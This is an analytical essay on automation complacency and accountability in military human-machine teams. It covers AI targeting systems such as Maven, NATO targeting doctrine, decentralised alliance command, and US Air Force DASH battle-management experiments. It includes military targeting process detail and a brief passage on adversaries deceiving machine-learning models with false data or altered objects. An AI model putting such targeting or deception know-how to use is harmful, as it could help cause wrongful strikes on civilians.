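# Accountability and automation complacency in military human-machine teams

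## What human-machine teams are, and what complacency and accountability mean

A human-machine team consists of people and automated or AI systems that share a military task. The machine may be a vehicle, such as a drone, or software on a staff officer's screen. Air-defence crews have worked since the 1980s with systems that can fire without a human command. In recent years, armed forces, including those of NATO members, have also brought AI into intelligence work, planning and target selection, which large staffs used to do by hand. In such teams, people may check the machine's output too little, and when person and machine together make a mistake, it can be hard to establish who is accountable.

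Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that even the most autonomous military AI systems usually work alongside people, and that the main danger lies in how people use and over-rely on them, more than in the technology alone.

### Three examples

One soldier supervising six drones over a stretch of road is a small human-machine team. Software flies each drone along its route and draws a box around anything in the video that resembles a military vehicle. The soldier cannot watch six feeds at once, so he or she looks mostly where a box appears. If jamming cuts the radio link, a drone may have to complete its attack alone. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) therefore distinguishes AI for weapons that have lost contact with their operator from AI that processes intelligence or nominates targets.

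*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. In each, a crew works with a radar and missiles. The system detects aircraft and missiles, and either the crew or the system must then label each radar track as friend, unknown or hostile, using its position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to a coded radio query ("identification friend or foe").

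A targeting cell is a group of staff who find targets and match them to weapons, now often with the help of a decision-support system. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines these systems as computerised tools whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform human decisions, which can include whom to detain and for how long. A well-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which US forces used in exercises and later in the war with Iran. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that in the exercises, the US 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the best-known targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people, where the earlier cell had more than 2,000. The comparison is between exercises and a war, and it concerns efficiency, which does not ensure that the targets are correct.

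### Approving an action and interrupting one

The Patriot can run in several modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system identifies and ranks threats, and a crew member must order it to fire. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever meets set parameters, and the crew member can only halt the engagement. Writers on military AI often describe a person whose approval the system needs as "in the loop", and a person who can only stop it as "on the loop".

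A distracted crew that does nothing risks letting a real attack through if the system needs approval to fire, and risks killing a friendly pilot if the system fires unless someone vetoes it.

The same machine can work as an autonomous weapon or as a decision-support system, so its hardware does not determine which it is. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) use the Patriot missile system as an example in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention, so a false identification can lead straight to a strike. A decision-support system does harm only if a person accepts its output and acts on it. Which category a system belongs to depends on its configuration, the rules of engagement and the orders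 of the day.

Operators can have the right to approve strikes without scrutinizing them. An operator who approves everything produces the same strikes as the automatic mode, only later, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that people can come to approve recommendations passively. Kahn says that having a "human in the loop" gives people a false sense of security. She also describes a case in which less human control is safer. During a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, US Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick of the F/A-18 because the flight computer sets the climb angle more reliably than they do. They remain responsible for the aircraft and monitor the launch closely.

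People can also exercise control before the action starts, by limiting the types of target, the area and the duration of a mission. If a drone loses its link, these limits are the only human control left.

### The targeting cycle, and the work that software has taken over

The targeting cycle is the process of finding a possible target, checking and approving it, striking it, and assessing the result. The November 2021 edition of *AJP-3.9*, NATO's joint targeting doctrine, divides the cycle into six phases. In practice the phases overlap and repeat.

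The cycle begins with the commander's intent. The North Atlantic Council, where member governments sit, approves broad sets of targets, and the commander of the joint force turns political direction into objectives and guidance. Blanchard and Bruun regard meaningful AI support at this level as more an aspiration than a reality so far, although wargaming software may influence goals indirectly.

The second phase, target development, has changed a great deal. Analysts used to collect drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents from separate systems, some of them as printouts, before they could work out what an object was. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel who was the founding director of the project behind Maven. He says staff spent about 97 per cent of their time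 gathering the data and 3 per cent analysing it. Maven puts the sources on one map, and image-recognition software labels possible targets. Other systems reportedly nominate individuals whose recorded behaviour correlates with that of existing suspects.

People still validate the target. Under NATO doctrine, intelligence staff check the accuracy of the supporting intelligence, and a board with operations, intelligence and legal staff decides whether the target is lawful and fits the commander's guidance. Validation also covers the accuracy and credibility of the sources, so when a source is a label from image-recognition software, the board would seem to need to know how often, and in what conditions, such labels are wrong.

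In the third phase, staff work out which weapon or other means would have the desired effect, and what it would do to civilians nearby. Maven can now propose and rank the available aircraft or launchers, and a user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes another tool from Palantir, Maven's main contractor, which scans unstructured data for signs of civilians at risk. The claims that it is useful come from Palantir's own engineers.

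The commander then approves a prioritised list of targets, which amounts to a formal order to engage them. NATO doctrine requires formal records of the decision-making and the advice given, especially in this phase and in target development. Software transmits the request up the chain of command. A person still makes the decision, but chooses among options that software has already filtered and ranked.

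Execution, the fifth phase, has its own shorter sequence: find, fix the location, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. Final approval comes in the "target" step. According to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, staff used to go through eight or nine systems between a detection and a strike, moving detections from one to the next by hand. With Maven, an operator can do this in one system. The manual transfers were slow and created many chances for error, but each one presumably also meant that another person looked at the target.

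In the last phase, staff assess the damage, track civilian casualties and recommend whether to strike again. Here too, software can sort the imagery and help draft the reports.

The gain in speed is large. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the American admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that AI tools can reduce processes that take hours, sometimes days, to seconds. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigour or judgement. But its figures cover speed, staff numbers and the number of targets struck, and a loss of rigour would not show up in any of these.

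### Complacency, bias, aversion and calibrated trust

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. The definition needs a standard because nobody can check everything. Suppose a share *p* of the system's outputs is wrong, a check catches a wrong output with probability *d*, acting on a wrong output does harm *L*, and checking does harm *c*, mostly through delay. Checking is worthwhile whenever *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*. By this standard, a soldier is not complacent for skipping the check when a wrong label would at worst send a drone on a wasted flight, but usually is for skipping it before a strike on what may be a family car, even if only one label in 200 is wrong. In air defence, *c* can be very high because the missile may arrive during the check.

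Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It differs from complacency, which concerns how much a person checks. The two often occur together, and Kahn and colleagues, like much of the policy literature, use "automation bias" for both. They divide the resulting errors into omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, and commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong machine advice. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting machine advice that is right or better than one's own judgement.

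In this invented example, one operator commits all three errors. A corporal watches drone video in which software marks rocket launchers with a box. In the morning she makes an omission error. The software misses a launcher under camouflage netting, and although fresh vehicle tracks lead to the netting, she does not look there because there is no box on the screen. At noon she makes a commission error. The software marks a farm truck loaded with irrigation pipes, and she approves the strike without opening a second camera feed that shows farm workers lifting the pipes off by hand. By evening she has learned of the mistake and no longer believes the system, which leads her to make an aversion error. The software marks a real launcher in open ground and a radar confirms it, but she rejects the alert, and the launcher fires on a neighbouring unit.

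The software was equally good all day, but no single level of trust would have prevented both errors, because she trusted it too much at noon and too little in the evening. Calibrated trust means relying on a system according to how reliable it is in the situation at hand. Here, she would rely on the software for vehicles in open ground and look for herself where there is netting or where civilian objects resemble weapons. She can do this only if someone has told her where the software fails.

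An outcome alone does not show whether someone was complacent. The corporal might have studied both cameras carefully and still mistaken the pipes for rockets, or she might have checked nothing and been right by luck. Evidence about complacency therefore has to show what people looked at as well as what they decided.

People's stated attitudes toward automation reveal little about how much they rely on it. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, a War on the Rocks article by two serving US officers and a researcher, cites a Pew survey in which 82 per cent of Americans were at least as wary of AI as excited about it. The article contrasts this with drivers who fell asleep in partly automated cars, and with the finding that drivers with anti-lock brakes went faster and followed more closely. It applies this evidence to soldiers by analogy, which is suggestive but no substitute for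 observing soldiers. Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, concedes that nobody yet knows how strong automation bias will be in Army units under the stress of combat.

### Four meanings of accountability

Suppose the strike on the farm truck killed its driver. People who ask who is accountable may mean any of four things.

They may mean who caused the death, which does not settle who was at fault. The corporal caused it by approving the strike, but so did the engineers whose training images contained too few farm vehicles, and perhaps an officer who had told her to clear alerts quickly.

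They may mean who deserves blame, a moral judgement that depends on what each person knew, could have found out and had time to do. If the corporal had ten seconds and no second camera, much of the blame belongs to whoever arranged her work that way.

Legal liability is narrower because it requires a rule, a breach of that rule and a body with authority to decide on it. NATO doctrine holds individuals at all levels, including government, responsible for complying with the law of armed conflict. Those who carry out an attack must rely on the facts available to them and on those "that they should reasonably have obtained". Facts from a camera feed that the corporal could have opened but did not may well be among these. A lower commander remains responsible even if a higher headquarters has validated the target.

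Finally, accountability may mean the duty to explain what happened and put it right. Someone must reconstruct the decision, report it to those entitled to know, and change the software, the training or the orders. An army can have this duty even when nobody broke a law or deserves blame. Fulfilling it depends on records that contain more detail than the word "approved".

Accountability in the full sense is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. Philosophers and lawyers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where no person can fairly bear responsibility for a harm done with a machine.

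Kahn expects armed forces to handle accountability in human-machine teams much as they do when ships run aground or aircraft crash, by writing rules that assign responsibility to commanders and operators. Such rules can settle who is liable, but they do not necessarily make anyone check the AI's output more carefully. Hay describes an incentive for commanders to defer to the AI, because they can defend a mistake by saying they used the most advanced tool available, whereas a mistake based on their own judgement may look negligent. This incentive is plausible, but its strength among serving commanders has not been shown.

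### Why dispersed units raise the stakes

Both problems become more serious when units operate far apart and out of contact under mission command, in which superiors state the intent and subordinates choose how to achieve it. NATO already wants targeting to be controlled at the lowest level reasonably possible. Its doctrine also provides for dynamic targeting, in which forces engage targets that emerge during current operations, sometimes unexpectedly, and must develop and validate them in the time available. The doctrine acknowledges that commanders may have to accept more risk for the most urgent targets.

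AI could give such a unit some of the analytical power of a headquarters, but the headquarters also housed the quality controllers, the validation board and the legal adviser. Without them, the unit acts faster and with fewer checks, so more depends on each operator's scrutiny, and there may be little time for it. Probasco reports that US Army leaders want firing units to be able to make 1,000 decisions an hour, each to choose or dismiss a target. If one cell of 20 people made all of them and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention.

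Whether this is a bad trade-off depends on what operators do in those 72 seconds. A dispersed unit may lose little by acting alone if the software makes mistakes less often than the staff it replaces and operators carefully check the situations it handles badly. But if they approve whatever appears on the screen, nobody else will catch the software's errors before they reach the target.

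## The argument that decentralised teams make an alliance more resilient

Armed forces accept the risks of dispersal because they expect an enemy to destroy whatever they concentrate in one place. In June 2026, Air Chief Marshal Sir John Stringer, NATO's Deputy Supreme Allied Commander Europe, told Business Insider that the "big single air operation center" would have to change (Baker, *The era of big central air operation centers is over for NATO*). Western air forces have directed their campaigns from a few large centres since the Gulf War of 1991. This worked well while no opponent could reach the centres, but Russia and China now have missiles that can. Stringer wants mobile, redundant command, with the work of a headquarters spread over several sites, ships and aircraft.

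He did not claim that this would make the work any easier. "Getting everybody in one place is easy," he told Baker, and every step away from that makes coordination harder. His remedy was investment in communications, and AI does not come up in the interview. Other authors have added the idea that AI could take over much of the extra work. Put together, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

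1. An enemy will attack headquarters and the links between headquarters and units.
2. A unit that knows its commander's intent can carry on without further orders.
3. AI can give a small unit the analysis and planning that used to require a large staff.
4. Allied units that lose contact with their headquarters can therefore keep acting together.

### Attacks on headquarters

The expectation of attack has the strongest support. Ukraine has kept its aircraft, air defences and command centres moving since 2022, and Baker cites an American general who says this is why Ukraine lost few aircraft on the ground in the first 18 months. The general was talking about aircraft, but a headquarters that never moves is at least as easy to find as an aircraft that stays in one place.

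The idea also predates the war and current AI. Boera (2016), in *Preserving Our C2 Edge*, saw considerable merit in distributing control at a time when the US Air Force ran 13 air and space operations centres. Dan (2025), in *Evolving C2 for Decisive Air Power*, argues for distributed control in NATO. Dan, a Turkish brigadier general responsible for plans at NATO's Allied Air Command, was writing in the journal of the Joint Air Power Competence Centre in Germany. He considers it unrealistic to protect command centres completely, and would place their staff at separate sites so that each group can stand in for the others.

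NATO already practises dispersing its aircraft. According to NATO (2026), forces from up to 18 member states deployed more than 200 aircraft and other aerial assets to 20 locations in June 2026 for the exercise Ramstein Flag. The exercise showed that the alliance can disperse its aircraft, but commanding them under missile attack is harder.

### Mission command and how much it delegates

NATO defines mission command as a philosophy of "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, quotes this definition and traces the practice to the Prussian army of the 19th century. Armies had begun to move too fast and too far for a central commander to follow, so the Prussian generals let their subordinates decide more. The American colonel John Boyd, whose lectures the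 article draws on, compared this arrangement to a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent in return for wide freedom in how to do so.

In a hypothetical example, a brigade commander orders a company to keep the enemy away from a bridge until evening so that a neighbouring battalion has time to withdraw. At noon the radio fails, and enemy vehicles appear at a ford three kilometres to the north. A company that knows only the order stays at the bridge, but one that also knows the reason sends part of its force to the ford, because an enemy crossing there would also catch the battalion.

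Decentralised execution in this sense depends on good working relationships as well as well-written orders. The UK government's summary *AJP-01, Allied Joint Doctrine*, which covers NATO's highest-level doctrine, lists trust, mutual understanding and clear communication between leaders and subordinates as the things mission command relies on. People who have served together for years already have these, but an alliance has to build them between officers who may have first met in an exercise the month before.

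Sources disagree about how much a headquarters should delegate. According to the UK government's summary, NATO's air doctrine prefers centralised control with decentralised execution because aircraft are fast, have a long reach and are easily misdirected. Dan would distribute control as well. Long-term planning would stay at the centre, but subordinate headquarters could write the air tasking order, which assigns missions to aircraft for the near term. One of them might approve strikes on fleeting targets in its region, and another might take over air defence in its sector if the main centre went down. The Defence Horizon Journal article argues for centralising only the intent. It points out that even the Russian army, which it regards as the model of rigid command, leaves execution to subordinates.

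This matters for resilience because a unit that is only allowed to carry out orders has nothing to do once its last tasking order runs out. To keep operating for days without new orders, it needs the authority to plan and people or software that can do the planning.

### Software in place of a staff

Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, come closest to making the whole argument. Their policy guide for American and British forces is a joint work of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American non-profit. They expect automated staff work to let smaller formations plan operations, organise supplies, coordinate with their neighbours and assign assets that higher headquarters used to hold. A unit on a fragmented battlefield could then plan with whichever neighbours it could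 still reach, without waiting for direction from above. The guide draws on three workshops, a literature review and expert consultations, but its claims about small units are informed forecasts that nobody had tested.

In its Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026, NATO similarly expects AI running "at the tactical edge" (on equipment with forward units) to improve soldiers' situational awareness and let them operate more autonomously when an enemy contests their communications. The strategy gives direction to planners and contains no evidence that the software has these effects.

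Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), a discussion draft dated 14 July, makes the boldest version of this argument. It promises commanders a "tireless digital staff" of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks without a prompt at each step. According to the draft, a plan for a whole theatre of operations can take up to two years to write, and much of it becomes irrelevant once the enemy moves. Agents would rerun simulations as events unfold and offer the commander updated options. Scale AI sells such software, so it has an interest in the conclusion, and the draft leaves the operational evidence to later papers.

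Dan gives AI a much smaller part, mentioning it once in his recommendations as something to pursue "where feasible" to relieve pressure on personnel. His many other recommendations cover doctrine, training, communications and hardened buildings. So the case for dispersing headquarters does not depend on AI. AI affects the narrower question of whether the small groups that remain can do staff work as well as the large headquarters did.

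NATO's exercises have not yet settled whether decentralised teams make the alliance more resilient. Vanderostyne (2026), in *Centralised Command, Distributed Control, Disconnected Training?*, reports that STEADFAST DUEL 2025 was NATO's first operational-level exercise to use distributed command on a large scale, and that participants used the Maven Smart System. Vanderostyne, a Belgian air force officer at the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, also writes that participants in such exercises would have made significantly different tactical decisions if they had faced jamming and overloaded data links. Exercises can measure whether connected headquarters do staff work faster, but this does not show that a headquarters could do it competently after losing its connections.

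### How much a shared component costs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alliance has four command nodes, that each has a 0.7 probability of staying usable through an attack, and that the fate of one does not affect the others. The probability that all four fail is 0.3^4, or 0.0081, so the probability that at least one survives is about 0.992. For a single headquarters with the same protection, it would be 0.7. The alliance can easily lose this advantage if the nodes do not fail independently.

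If none of the four nodes can work without the same AI model or database, and that component fails with probability 0.1 independently of the nodes, the probability that command continues falls to 0.9 × 0.992, or 0.893. The risk of losing command entirely rises from 0.8 per cent to 10.7 per cent, about thirteenfold.

| Arrangement | Probability that command continues |
|---|---|
| One headquarters | 0.700 |
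| At least one of four independent nodes | 0.992 |
| Four nodes, shared component fails with probability 0.1 | 0.893 |
| Eight nodes, same shared component | 0.900 |
| Four nodes, shared component fails with probability 0.05 | 0.942 |
| Four nodes, shared component fails with probability 0.1, manual fallback | 0.980 |
| At least three of four independent nodes | 0.652 |

Doubling the number of nodes hardly helps, because the shared component sets a ceiling of 0.9. Making that component more reliable does help, and so does adding a fallback. In the manual fallback row, each node is assumed to have a 0.4 chance of surviving the attack and doing the work by hand when the software is down. Even this limited ability to work by hand closes most of the gap.

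The figures measure only whether at least one node can still command, which is a minimal requirement. If a task needs three of the four nodes at the same time, for instance because each controls one country's air defences, the probability drops to 0.652, lower than for a single headquarters that could do the whole job. Dispersal therefore helps when any surviving node can take over from the others, but can do harm when the alliance has only divided one job among them. Dan's proposal meets the condition for helping only if each node has the equipment, experience and people to take on additional functions, as he himself requires.

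The assumption that nodes fail independently is also optimistic. An enemy who has learned to recognise one command post by its radio emissions can look for the same pattern elsewhere, and jamming can affect several posts at once. Dispersed units also share physical support. Prus, in *Ramstein Flag 2026 demonstrates NATO Agile Combat Employment across northern flank*, lists aerial refuelling, logistics, maintenance and help from the host nation among the things dispersed air operations rely on.

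The most serious omission from this calculation is the quality of decisions, because a node counts as usable even if it is attacking the wrong targets. Suppose two allies check each other's target identifications, and each one's software mistakes 5 per cent of farm trucks for rocket launchers. If their errors are independent, both programs mislabel the same truck in only 0.25 per cent of cases, so comparing their results exposes nearly every mistake. If both allies run the same model on similar images, they will make mostly the same mistakes, and the rate of shared errors will approach 5 per cent. The second check then catches few errors, although it may still reassure the people who rely on it. Real systems from different suppliers probably fall between these cases, since their developers may have trained them on similar data.

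### One architecture or several

Vanderostyne nevertheless wants NATO to adopt a unified battle management architecture, a software framework that combines data from all sensors in one interface. He argues that an operator under stress will make mistakes if the screen in the command post differs from the one used in training. But a shared system also gives an opponent a single target across the alliance.

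The danger includes deception as well as breakdown. Kaushal and colleagues describe how an enemy can feed false data to a machine-learning system or slightly alter an object to make the system misclassify it, as researchers have done by putting stickers on road signs. They also report that Russian and Ukrainian forces have made small changes to the GPS coordinates in each other's systems, and that success has depended on noticing such errors early, which is a task for people. An opponent who finds one weakness in a shared model can use it against every unit that runs the model without causing an outage that those units would see.

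Supporters of a common architecture can reply that it does not have to run on a single server. Vanderostyne's own example is Delta, the Ukrainian command system, which combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors and runs on laptops and telephones. He credits its dispersed nodes for its ability to keep working under cyberattack and jamming. NATO's digital strategy calls for a primary, an alternate, a contingency and an emergency solution for every mission-critical service. These measures protect against the loss of a site or a link, but not against a fault in every copy of the software or a bad update that reaches every copy at once.

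Separate national systems would share fewer faults, but they might not work together. Scale AI warns that European states could end up with "AI islands" unable to connect in a crisis. The company would profit if they bought a common layer, though the problem it describes is real. It also concedes that poorly designed decision-support systems could become single points of failure through dependence on a supplier, foreign policy decisions or interrupted supply chains.

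A reasonable compromise would be common data formats and independently developed models for the most consequential tasks, such as identifying targets. This would cost more than using one model across the alliance. Practising without the software is cheaper, and in the calculation above it recovers most of what is lost by sharing a component, if units keep up the skill.

### The temptation to centralise

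AI can equally strengthen the headquarters. Kaushal and colleagues report that China's People's Liberation Army mostly envisages using it this way. Chinese planners expect communications to hold and AI to relieve senior commanders of information overload, so that a theatre commander can direct tactical formations closely. Kaushal and colleagues leave open which approach will prove better.

Western commanders will have the same tools and may feel the same temptation. If the Prussian generals delegated because they could not follow the battle, a general who can watch every platoon on a screen has one less reason to delegate. The Defence Horizon Journal article quotes a prediction from the 1990s that mission command would end with the last non-digital company command.

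Close control from above, however, ends when the communications link fails, which is the situation the resilience argument concerns. The article therefore treats centralisation and decentralisation as two ends of a scale, along which commanders should move as the mission requires. Vanderostyne sees the role of central command as setting priorities and keeping the effort together, which does not require supervising every move.

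This reply is sound but incomplete, because it assumes that a unit can switch to making its own decisions. A company whose headquarters has used AI to correct its every decision for six months will have had little practice in deciding for itself when the link fails. Its officers may not know which decisions they are then entitled to make. Dan proposes settling in peacetime who may decide what, and rehearsing those arrangements with degraded communications. These steps require no AI, but they do require senior officers to stand back even when a working link would let them intervene.

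### Differences between allies

Unlike a national army, an alliance also has to work with units that follow different countries' rules. Suppose, in another invented case, that three units from three countries lose contact with their common headquarters. The first unit's drone finds a rocket launcher near a village. The second unit has artillery in range, but its government forbids it to fire so close to houses without approval from the capital. The third may fire, but the first country's secrecy rules do not allow it to see the drone's video. No unit attacks the launcher, even though all three understand the commander's intent and have working software.

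Scale AI describes how headquarters staff spend much of their time clearing information by hand for release to allies. This is necessary because classification levels differ and governments place restrictions, known as national caveats, on their own forces. Faster analysis does not shorten this step unless governments agree to change it. Uncertainty about which country would be legally responsible for a wrong strike gives governments another reason to keep their caveats.

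Scale AI proposes that each country adjust where the data stay, who may see the results, and how much the agents may do by themselves for each mission. In a purely national operation, the data would stay in the country and the agents could have more authority. In a NATO mission such as the air patrols over the Baltic states, allies could query each other's sensors and exchange alerts, but the agents could only make recommendations, because several legal systems apply and commanders must first agree. This caution is sensible, but it means that the agents have the least authority in coalition operations and that commanders need working communications to reach agreement.

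Sharing results without the underlying data can also make them harder to check. In one of the company's scenarios, a British sensor on the North Atlantic seabed detects something unusual. An agent removes the secret details of the sensor and sends NATO's maritime headquarters an alert that gives the threat's identity, its heading and the system's confidence level. The alert arrives quickly because it contains so little secret information, but this also means the officer who receives it may be unable to examine the signal and has to take the stated confidence level on trust.

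Common technical standards help with part of this. NATO's digital strategy is generally advisory for member states, but it binds them when they join a shared network for a NATO-led operation. Forces assigned to NATO's supreme commander in Europe must also meet the agreed interoperability standards. Under the strategy, countries keep control of their own data. Standards can ensure that a Polish message is readable on a French computer, but French and Polish units may still have different rules of engagement.

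Common training also helps build mutual understanding. Vanderostyne describes a 2025 exercise in which a Danish air control unit brought in operators from the Swedish air force and the Danish navy to practise coordinating air-defence weapons over a common data link. Such understanding is easier to build between two neighbouring countries than across an alliance of more than thirty.

Even good training has limits when data links are down. Dan warns that the Ukrainian air force often operates in small groups, whereas large NATO operations combine many types of aircraft from several bases. He writes that these larger operations need data links that work at least some of the time, because a shared understanding of the intent is not enough. The conclusion that allied units can "keep acting together" is therefore plausible only in a modest sense. Units that have lost contact can each do something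 useful towards the same goal, but they cannot time a joint attack to the minute.

Local decisions can also have bad combined effects. Kaushal and colleagues compare this with financial markets, where automated trading gave individual traders more control over their own actions but made the market as a whole more complex and less predictable. If the comparison holds, commanders might manage their local battles better while the alliance finds it harder to predict what its own forces will do.

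### Whether software can serve an intent

Under mission command, subordinates are expected to depart from the plan when it no longer serves its purpose, and it is doubtful whether software can tell when that happens. RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* argues that manoeuvre warfare depends on qualitative judgements about what will affect the opponent's will, and that machines cannot make these judgements. Human-machine teams would therefore tend towards positional warfare, in which an army occupies favourable ground and wears down whoever attacks it.

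The claim is hard to defend when stated so categorically, because language models can now summarise an order and propose several ways to carry it out. A narrower version of the objection still holds. Boyd thought that the strength of German command lay in what superiors and subordinates could leave unsaid, and software that works from the written order has no access to this unless someone has entered it. In the earlier example of the company at the bridge, a planning tool told to keep the enemy on the far bank may well recommend blowing up the bridge, since this is quick and involves no loss of life. The brigade commander never forbade it, because both officers knew that the neighbouring battalion would withdraw across that bridge.

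Those who favour human-machine teams reply that the software only does the staff work, while a person interprets the intent. The Defence Horizon Journal article takes this position and insists that commanders must remain able to question and override the software's suggestions. But it also predicts that as junior leaders grow more confident in AI, they will follow its suggestions without much scrutiny, especially under time pressure, which a cut-off unit will usually face.

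Kaushal and colleagues note that decentralised command would give relatively junior officers more authority, for which they may need more training. Such training takes years. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, makes the same point about the specialists who direct air battles from NATO's ageing radar aircraft, whose expertise "cannot be surged in a crisis". Software can replace the hours a large staff would have spent on a plan much more readily than it can replace the experience of the one officer who would have noticed that the plan gave the battalion no way to cross a river.

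## What exercises and field trials have measured

The US Air Force has used a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to test how much staff work software can take over. Participants include battle managers, who follow the fighting on screens and direct aircraft and other forces. Software teams, mostly from companies, build tools for these operators, and the Air Force compares planning with and without the tools. It held three rounds in 2025, a larger experiment combining several tools in May 2026, and another round that July.

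### Fast plans with subtle errors

In DASH 1, a mixed American and Canadian staff worked through a combat scenario by hand and then a similar one with AI tools. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, the Air Force's initial analysis found that with the tools, the staff made decisions seven times as fast, dealt with twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the project, said the machines made about as many errors as the people did. Because the staff worked by hand first, practice may explain part of the doubling in problems handled, though it is very unlikely to explain the whole sevenfold gain in speed.

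DASH 2, in July 2025, covered a narrower task, choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. Seven teams built tools, and the Air Force compared crews working alone with crews using the software. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as crews working alone, and was about as accurate as humans. In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that share above 90 per cent.

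Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on the project, says in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes, but that not all of the software's plans were viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a plan that might pair a target with a weapon that has an infrared sensor without taking account of cloud. Such a plan looks sound unless the operator checks the weather, so a hurried operator is more likely to approve it than an absurd plan.

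The volume of output makes checking harder still. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At 30 seconds each, one person would need 50 hours to look at 6,000 solutions. In practice, an operator would look only at the few the software ranks highest and would miss a better plan ranked much lower.

### The round with British and Canadian operators

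In DASH 3, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British operators worked on complete courses of action, plans that also set out the timing, the route and the supporting forces. The problems included planning an air strike, rerouting aircraft whose home base had been damaged, and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 per cent of which were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and the best tool reached 97 per cent.

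Deb Henley works in public affairs for the 505th Command and Control Wing, whose 805th Combat Training Squadron helps run the experiments. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) adds that the Air Force evaluated the plans itself. Neither account names the assessors, gives their criteria, or says whether they knew which plans came from software.

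The 97 per cent figure is for one tool out of seven teams' work, and Henley gives no figure for the others. Picking the best performer after the event inflates its score. For example, if 80 per cent of each tool's plans were valid and the assessors judged 30 plans from each of seven tools, the top score would average about 89 per cent through luck alone. Luck could not explain the whole gap between 48 and 97 per cent unless the assessors judged very few plans, but it is a reason to expect the same tool to score lower next time.

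The conditions also favoured the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training. The operators were mostly specialists in air operations, and they had an hour for problems that also involved other domains, such as the electromagnetic spectrum. One, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience with electronic warfare. Operators and software received the same briefing package of about 20 pages, including tables of missile and jammer performance, but the operators often forgot or misremembered it under pressure. The company with the best tool had converted every spreadsheet and narrative into a form its algorithm could use.

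A fairer test of ordinary staff work would use familiar problems and the classified networks the operators normally use. The unfamiliar conditions are quite realistic for a dispersed unit, though, because it may have to plan outside its speciality when it can no longer reach the specialists at headquarters. The help with the data is less realistic, since a company is unlikely to have engineers at a cut-off command post to reformat the latest intelligence.

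The DASH simulations also did not fully include weather, Henley writes, so organisers announced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97 per cent figure therefore does not show that developers had fixed the kind of error Claude described two months after DASH 2. Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output from the AI), which is encouraging, but a plan that contains only true statements can still fail because it omits cloud cover.

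### The missing catch rate

The DASH 3 figures describe the plans that the software proposed. For a human-machine team, the share of accepted plans that are valid matters more, and it also depends on how many invalid plans the person catches. If a share *v* of the software's plans is valid, and a crew accepts all the valid plans and rejects a share *d* of the invalid ones, then the valid share of accepted plans is *v* / (*v* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *d*)). The table applies this formula to the two validity figures from DASH 2 and DASH 3, with invented values for *d*.

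| Share of invalid plans that the crew catches | Valid share of accepted plans, tool at 70% | Valid share of accepted plans, tool at 97% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 97.0% |
| Half | 82.4% | 98.5% |
| Nine in ten | 95.9% | 99.7% |

A careful crew with the weaker tool does almost as well as a crew that approves everything the better tool proposes. The Air Force has published values of *v* for particular tools, but the accounts of DASH contain no value for *d* and no mention of planted errors, which would have made it possible to measure *d*.

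Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, told Henley that she began as a sceptic and came to trust the tools more as she worked with them. She described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests that she expected to correct it. But trust can grow without becoming better calibrated. To show calibration, the experimenters would have to compare how often operators accepted good plans with how often they accepted bad ones.

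The Air Force may have some of this evidence. In DASH 2, its 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on operators' performance, workload and interaction with the tools to evaluate whether the tools led to more effective decisions. The U.S. Department of War article reports only the general conclusion that AI can speed up decisions while people remain at the centre.

### Several tools in a chain

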